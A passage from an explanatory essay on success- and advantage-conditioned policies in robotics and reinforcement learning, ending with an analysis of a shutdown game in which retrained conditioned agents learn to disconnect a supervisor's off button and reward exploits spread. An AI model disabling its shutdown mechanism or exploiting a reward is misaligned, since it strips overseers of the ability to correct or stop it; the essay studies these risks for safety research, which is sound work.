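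Strong guidance makes this more likely because it pulls the plan away from the recorded movements. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024), which steers generated trajectories towards a chosen policy, limits the guidance strength to keep errors in the dynamics small. Replanning after every action partly corrects for these errors because each new plan starts from where the robot really is. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a survey, also lists work on detecting infeasible plans automatically.

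Ajay and colleagues tested the effect of chance in a simulation where an arm pushes a block to a target. At each step, the environment replaced the chosen action with a random one with a fixed probability. They trained every method on separate data for each level of randomness and measured the success rate:

| Random actions | Decision Diffuser | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7% | 73.2% | 55.2% |
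| 5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 25.8% |
| 15% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 15.1% |

They attribute Decision Diffuser's decline to selecting for lucky outcomes. But CQL, which averages over luck, declined too, so much of the drop probably reflects a harder task. Selecting for luck better explains why Decision Diffuser lost its 11.5-point lead. The test also has no losses as heavy as those in the gambling game.

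### Conditioning on advantage

Robot developers have since moved from conditioning on the return to conditioning on the advantage:

advantage = expected return after the action − expected return from the situation

In the gambling game, the data policy earns −2.17 on average. Relative to that average, the safe action has an advantage of 3.17, the small gamble −0.33 and the large gamble −2.83. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage therefore always chooses the safe action.

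Frans and colleagues combine this with guidance by multiplying the data policy by an increasing function of the advantage, raised to the power of the guidance weight. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the data policy if the advantages are exact. In their experiments, all in simulation, they also applied guidance to policies conditioned on a goal state, which needed no value estimate. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a task of moving a cube using camera images. In a maze with teleporters, the success rate fell from 46% to 41%, a drop within the variation between training runs. For policies conditioned on advantage, more guidance helped only up to a point, after which performance collapsed.

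### π∗0.6 and its practice loop

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage conditioning on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written command and outputs arm movements. Their training method, RECAP, adds a line to the model's input that reads either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". After pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, it works as follows:

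1. Robots attempt a task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A separate value network learns to predict the return from the camera images. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large fixed amount, so in successful attempts the return is minus the number of steps remaining.
3. A program estimates the advantage of every recorded action and labels the highest ones positive. Human corrections always count as positive.
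4. The model learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. At run time, the label is always positive.

The advantage estimate in step 3 is

rewards over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now

If the value network predicts 300 more steps now and 220 more steps after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction.

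The developers choose how selective the label is. When the model practises a task, about 40% of recorded actions usually count as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, only 10% do. By the improbability bound, conditioning on the 10% label can make a type of movement at most ten times as common as it was in those records. Amin and colleagues prefer a strict label to a high guidance weight, which they found could lead to "overly aggressive motions". When they use guidance, they set the weight between about 1.5 and 2.5.

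The robots made espresso with a commercial machine, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. Adding data from the robots' own practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Conditioning accounts for only part of these gains. The espresso data contained 429 episodes with human corrections and 414 without, so the improvement there reflects both practice and corrections. T-shirt folding is a cleaner test because it used no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%, and two other ways of using the rewards did much worse on the same data. In another test, the model learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. According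 to the main text, this came from practice alone, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that test.

### How much luck a value estimate removes

Subtracting the current value removes luck that came before the action, so a robot that happens to start with an easy shirt gets no credit for it. Using the value after 50 steps removes luck much later in the attempt, because it replaces what actually happened after that point with an average. If a box jams four minutes after a good movement, the movement can still get a positive label.

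Luck within the 50 steps, about one second of control, can still affect the label. If a careless grab happens to catch the right corner of a shirt, the program may label it positive. In pre-training, Amin and colleagues used the actual rewards for the rest of the episode, so all later luck affects the label too.

In the gambling game, if the program subtracts the average of −2.17 from the actual reward, every winning gamble and every safe action has a positive advantage. Conditioning on "positive" is then the same as requesting a reward of at least 1, and the policy loses 1.38 on average. The loss is probably much smaller with laundry, since a failed grab usually wastes only a few seconds.

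The estimate also fails if the value network has memorised how every training episode ended. The network would then predict the exact number of remaining steps at every moment, so the outcome would never be better or worse than predicted and every advantage would be zero. The labels would depend only on small errors in the network's predictions.

Two later studies found this problem in practice. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, a large value network memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. *SimPT* (2026) reduced the problem by having networks label only episodes they had not trained on, then smoothing the predictions. This raised the success rate in simulation from 76.5% to 79.4%, a gain of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.4).

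### Successors in 2026

Other researchers have criticised the labels. *ALOE* (2026) reports that RECAP's estimates can credit a gripper for closing on nothing, and instead estimates the value of each action directly. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, argue that small errors in the value estimates flip many labels, and that a line of text has too little influence on the generated movement. They train a network to predict the label directly and feed the label into every layer of the part of the controller that generates actions. Their robot stacked bowls in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 17 for the best earlier method of this kind, and hung up keys in 17 of 30, compared with 10.

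The chess study is less encouraging. Success rates were 30% for plain imitation, 30% to 31% for three versions of advantage conditioning, and 33% for imitation of only the successful attempts. Conditioning gained nothing from the bad actions in the data, although learning from them is supposed to be its advantage over filtering. RECAP's results therefore seem to depend heavily on the quality of the value network and the labels.

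Physical Intelligence's next model, introduced in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), is again told directly what result to reach. According to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*, it accepts labels for speed and quality, as well as pictures of what a step should achieve, which a small world model can generate while the robot works. This resembles Decision Diffuser, in which one model generates a future state and another generates the actions to reach it, and it could fail in the same way if the picture shows something the arm can't do. *GigaBrain-0.5M∗* (2026) similarly conditions its actions on a world model's predictions of value and future states.

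### Planning and safety checks

Diffuser is a planner in a fairly strong sense, because it generates an explicit route and can generate a different one for a new goal without retraining. But it learned what actions do from its training records. If someone blocked a corridor after training, Diffuser would probably keep generating routes through that corridor until it was trained on new data.

π∗0.6 generates no such route to the end of its task. It names the next subtask and produces a short burst of movement, always with the same "positive" label. The comparison of consequences took place earlier, when the value network scored the recorded actions. Its behaviour at run time is therefore closer to a well-trained habit, although the training process selected that habit for its effects.

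Repeated practice brings the system closer to a maximiser, because each round's policy supplies data for the next. The prior then reflects the system's own behaviour as well as that of the human demonstrators. Amin and colleagues keep the old data and restart each round from the pre-trained model, which they found helps avoid drift. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, stresses that conditioning only shifts probability towards good actions the policy already produces. This is true of a single round, but over several rounds a movement that was rare in the demonstrations can become common.

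The safety checks in this work mostly measure task success. Amin and colleagues count an espresso attempt as a failure if the robot drops the coffee holder or spills the coffee, and operators watched some of the attempts and could step in. The researchers report no separate test for collisions, excessive force or risk to bystanders. Their reward depends only on time and failure, so a faster movement that passes close to someone's hand gets a better label unless a rater marks the attempt as failed.

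Some methods let the user specify results to avoid. Decision Diffuser can take a negated constraint, and *DynaGuide* (2025) uses a separate forecasting model to steer a robot's actions away from unwanted outcomes shown in pictures. Both methods make the named outcome less likely but don't rule it out, and they don't cover dangers the user did not name.

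## Three toy problems that show when conditioning becomes planning

Physical Intelligence's robots improved through a combination of conditioning, value estimates, human corrections and repeated practice, so their results can't show how much planning comes from conditioning alone. Problems small enough to solve by hand are better for this. A choice between two gambling machines shows how little one round of conditioning may change. In a card game, a predictor underrates the best opening because its forecasts assume weak play afterwards, and in a stock market it wrongly treats its own trades as evidence about prices. Retraining the predictor on its own results changes its behaviour a great deal in some of these problems and hardly at all in others.

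### The most that one round can gain

With the two machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on a win raised a random player's success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Russo proves that any policy with a larger gain must move further from the player's original policy.

The proof measures the size of a move by the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

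The conditioned player picks the better machine with probability 0.505 instead of 0.5, so the size of the move is 2 × 0.005² / 0.5 = 0.0001. Always picking the better machine would be a move of size 1, ten thousand times as large.

Methods that improve a policy in steps often restrict each step to a trust region, meaning the policies close enough to the old one for estimates of a change's effect to stay accurate. Normally the developer chooses the size of the region. Russo's theorem is that success conditioning gives exactly the best policy, by those estimates, within a chi-squared trust region whose size comes from the data. That size is a quantity Russo calls action-influence:

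action-influence = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

Each action counts in proportion to how often the behaviour policy takes it. For the two machines, action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, the same as the chi-squared divergence. The relative improvement, 0.00005 / 0.5, is 0.0001 as well. Russo proves that the three are always equal:

relative improvement = size of the policy change = action-influence

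The reason is that conditioning multiplies each action's probability by its success rate divided by the average, so the new success rate is the average of the squared success rates divided by the average success rate. Subtracting the old average leaves the variance divided by the average, and dividing by the average again gives action-influence. In the office worker's choice of transport, the on-time rates have a variance of 0.024 and an average of 0.6, so action-influence is 0.024 / 0.36, or one fifteenth, and conditioning raised her on-time rate by one fifteenth, from 60% to 64%.

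In a task with several steps, the identity holds in every situation for the gain from changing only the current move. The full gain is at least as large, because the later moves improve too. Exact conditioning can therefore never lower the success rate. If it fails, it does so by barely changing the policy, and a developer can see this in advance by comparing the two policies' probabilities, without running the new one. (A trained network only approximates the conditioned policy. In a deterministic environment, Russo shows that an excess training loss of Δ changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), so a loss of 0.02 could cost ten percentage points.)

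A limit on chi-squared divergence is also unusually strict about rare actions. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in a million times. With a chi-squared limit of 1, a new policy can take it at most about 0.1% of the time. The same limit on the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, would allow almost 10%. Like the improbability bound, the chi-squared limit restricts useful rare actions as much as dangerous ones.

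### Thresholds and the wrong kind of success

The guarantee covers only the event that the developer conditions on, so the gambling game doesn't contradict it. Asking for a reward of 5 made that reward more frequent, from one game in six to one in two, but led to an average loss of 5. The average reward fell because the label "paid 5" contains no information about what happens in the other games.

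Russo describes a label that does track the average return. The developer rescales all returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so a run with a return of 0.7 counts as a success 70% of the time. The overall success rate then equals the average rescaled return, and conditioning on success can't lower that average. In the gambling game, it would raise the average reward from −2.17 to −1.69. This method is safe but improves results slowly, and developers usually prefer a threshold, which counts every run above a certain return as a success.

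A threshold is a proxy for the average return, and Russo gives an exact formula for what it does to the immediate gain:

gain with proxy / gain with faithful label = √(proxy action-influence / true action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between each action's value under the proxy and its true value. A proxy can therefore beat the faithful label if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them roughly correctly. If the correlation is negative, separating the actions more sharply makes the policy worse faster.

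Russo illustrates this with 100 gambling machines whose payouts lie between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but mostly pay close to nothing or close to the maximum. The remaining machine averages 0.9 and nearly always pays something near that. A player who picks at random chooses the good machine 1% of the time and averages 0.504. The results of one round follow from the payout distributions:

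| Condition | Good machine passes | Other machines pass | Share of good machine | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the gain because the good machine clears it reliably and the others mostly don't. At 0.99, the volatile machines are more likely to pass than the good one, so the policy does worse than choosing at random.

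This reconciles the theorem with the failures that Paster and colleagues found, but it doesn't help a developer much in choosing a threshold. Calculating the correlation requires the true average return of each action, and a developer who knew those averages could pick the best action directly. Conditioning on success was attractive because it seemed to make estimating those averages unnecessary.

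### A card game in which the best opening looks bad

Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which wins are labelled correctly, but one round of conditioning on winning still gives the wrong first move. The player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever comes next. Any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses.

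The model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them open with a heart, and half of those win, which accounts for a quarter of all games. One game in eight consists of three diamonds. The players therefore win 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of their games, and

P(opens with a diamond given a win) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3

Random players open with a diamond half the time, so conditioning on winning has made the best opening less likely. The model has learned the data perfectly. Among random players, a diamond opening wins only one game in four, because the player must then happen to choose two more diamonds. But once the conditioned model has opened with a diamond, it plays two more every time, because that is the only way left to win.

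The model chooses its first move as though a typical player from the data will make the later ones, even though the conditioned model will make them itself. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They expect it to make models too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row, particularly plans that most people in the data would have failed to finish.

The conditioned model still wins much more often than the random players because its better later play outweighs its worse opening. It wins whenever it opens with a diamond and half the time otherwise, for a win rate of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Russo's identity covers only the opening, where action-influence is 1/9. Changing only the first card would therefore raise the win rate by a ninth, from 3/8 to 5/12, and the rest of the improvement comes from the later cards.

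Suppose the developer now collects the model's own games, keeps the wins and trains on those. In these games a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so the odds of a diamond double:

| Round | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

The odds keep doubling. The model takes two rounds to get back to the random players' opening, and by the ninth round it opens with a diamond more than 99% of the time.

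An alternative is to request a what-if forecast for each opening and choose the opening with the higher win rate. On the original data, the forecast win rates are 1/4 for diamonds and 1/2 for hearts, so this program would play a heart every time and win half its games, fewer than the conditioned model. The incoherence remains because the forecasts still assume random play later in the game. Recomputing the forecasts for the improved player removes it, and a maximiser then finds the three diamonds in its second round.

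To test the effect of retraining, Douglas and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5:

| Model | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned on winning | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 |
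| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The scores rise as predicted, even for the second player, although the model always moved first in the fine-tuning games. Most of the gain came in the first retraining, and the model still played far from perfectly. It is less clear that a fall in incoherence caused the gain. Douglas and colleagues measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's moves with and without the condition, and for the first player it fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. Their theory predicts only that incoherence vanishes in the limit, so these results neither refute nor support it.

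### A trader who learns from his own trades

In the card game, the model is wrong about its future moves, but a model can also draw false conclusions from its past moves. The expert trader described earlier always profits because they know which way the price will move. A model that copies the trades without that information profits only half the time, but it predicts a profit every time.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error as a confusion between observing an action and intervening. If an observer sees the expert buy, the purchase is evidence that the price will rise. If the model picks "buy" by sampling at random, the purchase is evidence of nothing. The standard notation for an intervention is do(action), and the two calculations differ in a single term:

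P(profit given buy) = Σ P(profit given price, buy) × P(price given buy) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(profit given do(buy)) = Σ P(profit given price, buy) × P(price) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The sums are over two cases, a rising price and a falling one. In the first line, the purchase raises the probability of a rising price from one half to one. In the second line, that probability stays at one half, because a choice made without knowing the price gives no information about it.

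A model cannot determine from the data which line to use. Suppose the trader has no special knowledge but places such large orders that each purchase pushes the price up and each sale pushes it down. The records would be the same, but a model with the same money would now be right to predict a profit. Ortega and colleagues stress that calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, as well as the probabilities.

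When a model acts repeatedly, this mistake can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated five gambling machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. The model imitates the expert, but starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it happens to try machine 3 first and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice also multiplies those odds by six. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%. With the same mistake, a win would multiply the odds by 18.

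In the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, this model settled on the best machine once and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. A model that treated its own choices as interventions, and so learned only from the payouts, was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often each model succeeds, but the calculation explains the pattern.

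Douglas and colleagues call such errors auto-suggestive delusions and suggest that they contribute to false statements by language models. A model that can't identify a paper's author may output a guess such as "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

Asking for a result can produce the same delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that the user chooses the goal, so the goal, like the model's own actions, is not evidence about hidden facts. Suppose the expert made a 100% profit only on days when a share was about to double. If the user requests that profit, the model restricts its distribution to such days and buys the share, even though the request doesn't make today one of them. Here conditioning selects for a fact that was settled before the action and known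 only to the expert, whereas in the gambling game it selected for luck that came after the action.

The two failures need different remedies. In the gambling game, the model's forecasts for each action are correct, and a program that compared the average outcome of each action would play safe. In the stock market, the what-if forecast is wrong, so a program that compares the expected profit of every action does no better than one that conditions on profit.

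Ortega and colleagues propose to fix this during training by letting the model act and then asking the expert what the right action would have been. The developer penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever the model itself did. This requires an expert who is available to answer, and they say that doing the same with recordings alone is an open problem. They also say the problem is minor when the model's other observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew, because the model's own actions then add little false evidence.

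Douglas and colleagues prove that a simpler remedy works in their setting. If the model trades at random and the developer records the real results, purchases in the new data are profitable only half the time. A model trained on this data predicts ½, which is the correct answer for an intervention. Retraining once is enough, provided the hidden facts are drawn anew for each attempt.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The model learned from experts who always knew the full code, so it predicted with near certainty that the lock would open once it had set the last switches. They measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model was retrained on its own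 attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A model that was certain of an event with a true probability of one in four would score 1.39.

The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model that never saw the experts reached 0.05%. Retraining corrected the belief but couldn't supply the missing code. Similarly, once the trader's delusion is gone, buying and selling both succeed half the time, so action-influence is zero and conditioning on profit changes nothing in any later round.

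### What repetition does

Russo left open what happens when conditioning is repeated. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, answer this for a broad class of problems. If each round's policy generates the data for the next, the expected return never falls, and it approaches the highest expected return achievable using only actions that the starting policy sometimes takes.

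With a single move, the policy after k rounds has a simple form:

P(action after k rounds) ∝ P(action at the start) × (success rate of the action)^k

Each round of conditioning on a win therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the better gambling machine by 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02. The player chooses it 75% of the time after 55 rounds, 90% after 110, and 99% after about 230. Guiding a diffusion model with a weight of k follows the same formula, so it would produce the same policy as k rounds in one step. The office worker's table of guidance weights therefore also applies to repeated conditioning, and after 20 rounds of imitating her punctual mornings she would take a taxi 84% of the time.

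Brun and Sun's speed guarantee is weak for tasks with many steps. If later rewards count for less, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best return is at most proportional to (1/ε)^p, and p can be very large. With a discount of 0.9 per step, and a starting policy under which the best action in the worst situation is worth 0.5, their formula makes p about 98. This guarantees eventual success, but the bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of how long it takes. Standard planning methods that know the environment need far fewer rounds. Brun and Sun note that conditioning may converge faster in typical cases, as it does in the card game, and they see the slowness as a possible advantage because it avoids drastic changes.

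Parts of this result are older. Douglas and colleagues had proved it for tasks of fixed length with a single win-or-lose reward at the end. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved convergence for an existing algorithm. Brun and Sun point out that this algorithm's update is the same as success conditioning. Brun and Sun's main addition is an explicit limit on the number of rounds.

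Repetition also connects conditioning with ordinary reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods in that field, runs the current policy, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the success rate, and repeats. Success conditioning trains the network to imitate the successful runs. Russo shows that the first small training step is the same in both cases, apart from its size:

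direction of the imitation step = direction that raises the success rate / current success rate

If the developer takes many training steps before collecting new data, the network moves towards the conditioned policy for the old data. Collecting new data after every step, with no other change, makes the procedure REINFORCE.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same relation from the other direction, showing that the average imitation step over successful attempts equals the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. This is the gradient of the success rate divided by the success rate itself. For one task, the division only changes the step size. For a mixture of tasks, it also changes how much weight each task gets, since a task that the model solves 1% of the time gets a multiplier of 100 and one that it solves half the time gets a multiplier of 2. If every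 attempt at a task fails, the model has nothing to imitate and learns nothing from that task.

### Retraining on relabelled failures

These convergence results assume that the developer discards the failures. Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps them and relabels each one as a success at whatever it achieved. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem with two actions and two goals to show that this can stop the improvement altogether in a random environment.

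In their example, each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. The user requests the two goals equally often. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If the model starts with random actions, one round of retraining makes it take the matching action with probability 0.6, so it reaches the requested goal on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts. Further retraining doesn't change this. If the model starts with the best policy, one round of retraining lowers its success rate from 60% to 52%.

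This happens because relabelling pools attempts at both goals. Across the pool, the model takes each action half the time, so every round restarts from a prior of one half and the evidence never accumulates. If the developer kept only the attempts that reached the goal the user requested, each round would multiply the odds of the matching action by 1.5, raising its probability from 60% to 69%, then 77%, and on towards 100%.

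The problem disappears in deterministic environments, where an action that can't reach a goal never appears among the runs that reached it. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated relabelling leads to an optimal policy in these environments. It also proves that in slightly random environments the result is nearly optimal in some special cases, and more generally if the developer mixes a little random choice into every round. The paper describes the original Decision Transformer as essentially a single round of this process.

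### One round compared with many

The amount of planning in one round of conditioning varies widely across the three problems. One round captures 47% of the possible gain in the card game, 1% with the two machines, and none for the trader. Unlike plain imitation, it uses the recorded consequences of actions, but it makes only a single correction to someone else's policy. It underrates the diamond because it doesn't account for what would follow from its own new behaviour.

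With repeated rounds, the model learns the consequences of its own choices, and its behaviour approaches that of a maximiser. The prior then has only a small influence. Actions that the starting policy never took still have zero probability, rare ones take longer to become common, and in the proof by Douglas and colleagues, the starting proportions still determine how the model chooses between equally good actions.

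Repeated conditioning weakens the improbability bound. Suppose an action starts with a probability of one in a million and always succeeds, while everything else succeeds half the time. One round can at most double the action's probability, but twenty rounds make it more likely than all the other actions together. Repetition favours the action just as much if it succeeds by cheating or by taking a dangerous risk that the success label doesn't reflect. Russo calls conditioning a conservative operator, which is accurate for each round, but many rounds can produce a policy very far from the starting one.

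In practice, rare actions may drop out before this happens. The theorems assume exact probabilities, but a developer who samples 10,000 attempts per round has only a 1% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million action in the first round. Russo mentions the related risk that the process could stall on a poor policy because nothing forces it to explore. However, neural networks rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero, so a rare action missing from one round's data can still turn up later.

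Douglas and colleagues suggest using the faults of a single round for safety. Developers could choose training data so that a capable model misjudges what it can control, or expects to fail at certain long plans, and so avoids them. The card game shows how this might work, since the model opens with a diamond only a third of the time although it would play the rest of the sequence perfectly. But the protection would last only until someone retrained the model on its own successes. In the card game, three rounds are enough to make the diamond the more likely opening.

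## An agent with a shutdown button: conditioning compared with maximising

Douglas and colleagues suggested using the faults of a single round of conditioning for safety. A broader argument is that conditioned agents are safer than maximisers because they keep the habits of whoever produced their data. The usual test case is an off switch. A maximiser can rarely reach its goal after being switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch whatever that goal is. A conditioned agent may leave the switch alone because the players it imitates did.

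### The Shutdown Game

Raymond Douglas's *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (2024) makes this argument with a two-player game. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Player 1 plays an Atari game for a high score. Player 2 is a supervisor who, in 1% of games, presses a button that sets the score to zero and ends play. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time without giving up a move. The optimal policy is to disconnect it immediately, and ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually find this policy.

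Suppose a Decision Transformer learns from games in which players rarely disconnect the button. Because the supervisor rarely presses it, hardly any of the high-scoring games contain a disconnection. A model conditioned on a high score therefore plays well and usually leaves the button connected. If 1% of the recorded players disconnect it, then by Bayes' rule, conditioning on a high score raises the rate only to 1.01%.

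The effect is larger if shutdown is more common. Suppose the supervisor presses the button in half of all games, and a game without a shutdown succeeds with probability w. Then

P(disconnects given success) = 0.01 × w / (0.01 × w + 0.99 × 0.5 × w) = 2.0%

A maximiser disconnects the button in every game, while one round of conditioning only doubles a rare habit. But if the developer retrains the model on its own successes, the odds double again in each round:

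| Rounds | Disconnects the button | Games without a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the data) | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% |

A commenter on the post predicted this drift, which is an instance of the convergence Brun and Sun proved. With the original 1% chance of shutdown, the model would disconnect the button half the time after about 457 rounds.

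The same commenter asked where the recorded games come from. If an ordinary reinforcement learning agent played them, it may already have learned to disconnect the button. If the players moved at random, one round of conditioning won't produce good play, and further rounds will improve the play but also teach the model to disconnect the button. The argument works best with human players, who can be skilled and still leave the button alone for reasons unrelated to the score.

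### When shutdown is almost certain

Another comment distinguishes rare threats, which a conditioned model mostly ignores, from bottlenecks, which it learns to get past. The difference shows up if we keep the 1% habit and change only how often the supervisor presses the button:

| Chance of shutdown | Disconnects after one round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50% |
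| 99.9% | 91% |

So the more reliably the supervisor shuts the agent down, the more likely the conditioned agent is to prevent it. Douglas says the example would probably stop working if the supervisor needed to take two actions in a row to shut the agent down. He doesn't explain why, but the table points to a possible reason. Suppose the supervisor lifts a cover in half of all games and, after lifting it, presses the button 99% of the time. Recorded players who see the cover lifted disconnect the button 1% of the time. Once the cover is up, the 99% row of the table applies, and the agent disconnects the button half the time.

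The improbability bound doesn't prevent this. Players disconnect the button in 0.5% of the recorded games and in about 1% of the successful ones, as the bound allows. In most successful games the supervisor never touches the cover, but the real supervisor lifts it half the time whatever the model was conditioned on, so the agent disconnects the button in about 25% of real games. In a stochastic environment, the bound holds when the model generates a complete trajectory, but an agent that conditions again at every step can exceed it.

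### Small chances over many steps

If the agent can disconnect the button at every step and does so 2% of the time, the chance that it has done so at least once reaches 50% after 35 steps and 87% after 100. At that rate, most long games in the dataset would contain a disconnection, so a developer would probably notice. The risk is harder to spot in the data if the agent runs for much longer than the recorded players did. A behaviour with a one in 10,000 chance per step appears in only 1% of games that last 100 steps, but in 63% of runs that last 10,000.

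A commenter proposes lowering the model's temperature, a setting that makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two actions. The odds of disconnecting the button at each step fall from 2:99 to 4:9,801, or 0.04%, and the chance of disconnecting it at some point in 100 steps falls from 87% to 4%. But this only helps while disconnecting is the less likely action. After seven rounds of retraining, when the model disconnects the button 56% of the time, halving the temperature would raise the rate to 63%.

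A conditioned model also reproduces bad habits from its training data. The same thread describes a game in which 99% of recorded players start by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Nearly all winners slapped it too, so a model conditioned on winning slaps it in about 99% of games, while a maximiser wouldn't slap it.

### Marks's case for imitation

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Sam Marks, 2022) makes a more general argument, using pictures of cats as an analogy. A program that searches for the image a classifier scores most highly as a cat finds a jumble of fur, ears and whiskers. A generative model conditioned on the caption "cat" produces an ordinary picture of a cat. Marks expects a similar difference with actions, where a maximiser would produce a strange world that happens to score well and a conditioned model would produce a fairly normal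 one.

Human records also reflect values that the score leaves out. If people never knock over vases while doing a task, a model trained on their behaviour is unlikely to knock one over, even when that would earn a higher score. Because the model learns from records, it can also find out what breaks vases without breaking any. But it can't do much better than the best people in the data.

Marks lists three ways to condition on reward:

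- **A fixed level.** The user requests a score that would be good enough. An agent that aims for "good enough" is a satisficer.
- **A high percentile.** The user requests a score in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far, and raises the target as scores improve. Marks describes this as a quantilizer and prefers it to the other two.
- **Exponential weighting.** The program multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, as Levine did. Marks is more nervous about this one because it behaves more like a maximiser.

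Suppose ordinary games score 5, but one recorded game in a million uses an exploit that scores 20. A model conditioned on a score of exactly 5 never uses the exploit. A model that samples from the top 5% of games uses it once in 50,000 games. If each game is weighted by the exponential of its score, the exploit's odds are e¹⁵ / 1,000,000, or about 3.3 to 1, so the model uses it 77% of the time.

With retraining, the fixed target still never selects the exploit, but the percentile target can multiply the exploit's share by 20 each round. At that rate, the share rises from one in 50,000 to one in 2,500, then to 0.8% and 16%, and in the fifth round the exploit fills the top 5%. The method Marks prefers therefore needs a limit on retraining. A fixed target isn't always stable either, since the agent in the Shutdown Game had one throughout.

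### Quantilizers and their cost bound

The quantilizer in Taylor's 2016 paper ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of its trusted distribution, such as how often people take each action. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

P(action under the quantilizer) ≤ P(action under the trusted distribution) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and summing gives

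expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the trusted distribution / q

The bound holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has written down. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same cost limit achieves a higher expected utility. Quantilizing also answers the old objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since doing so can be a very effective way to get a good-enough result. A quantilizer will seldom build one if people seldom do.

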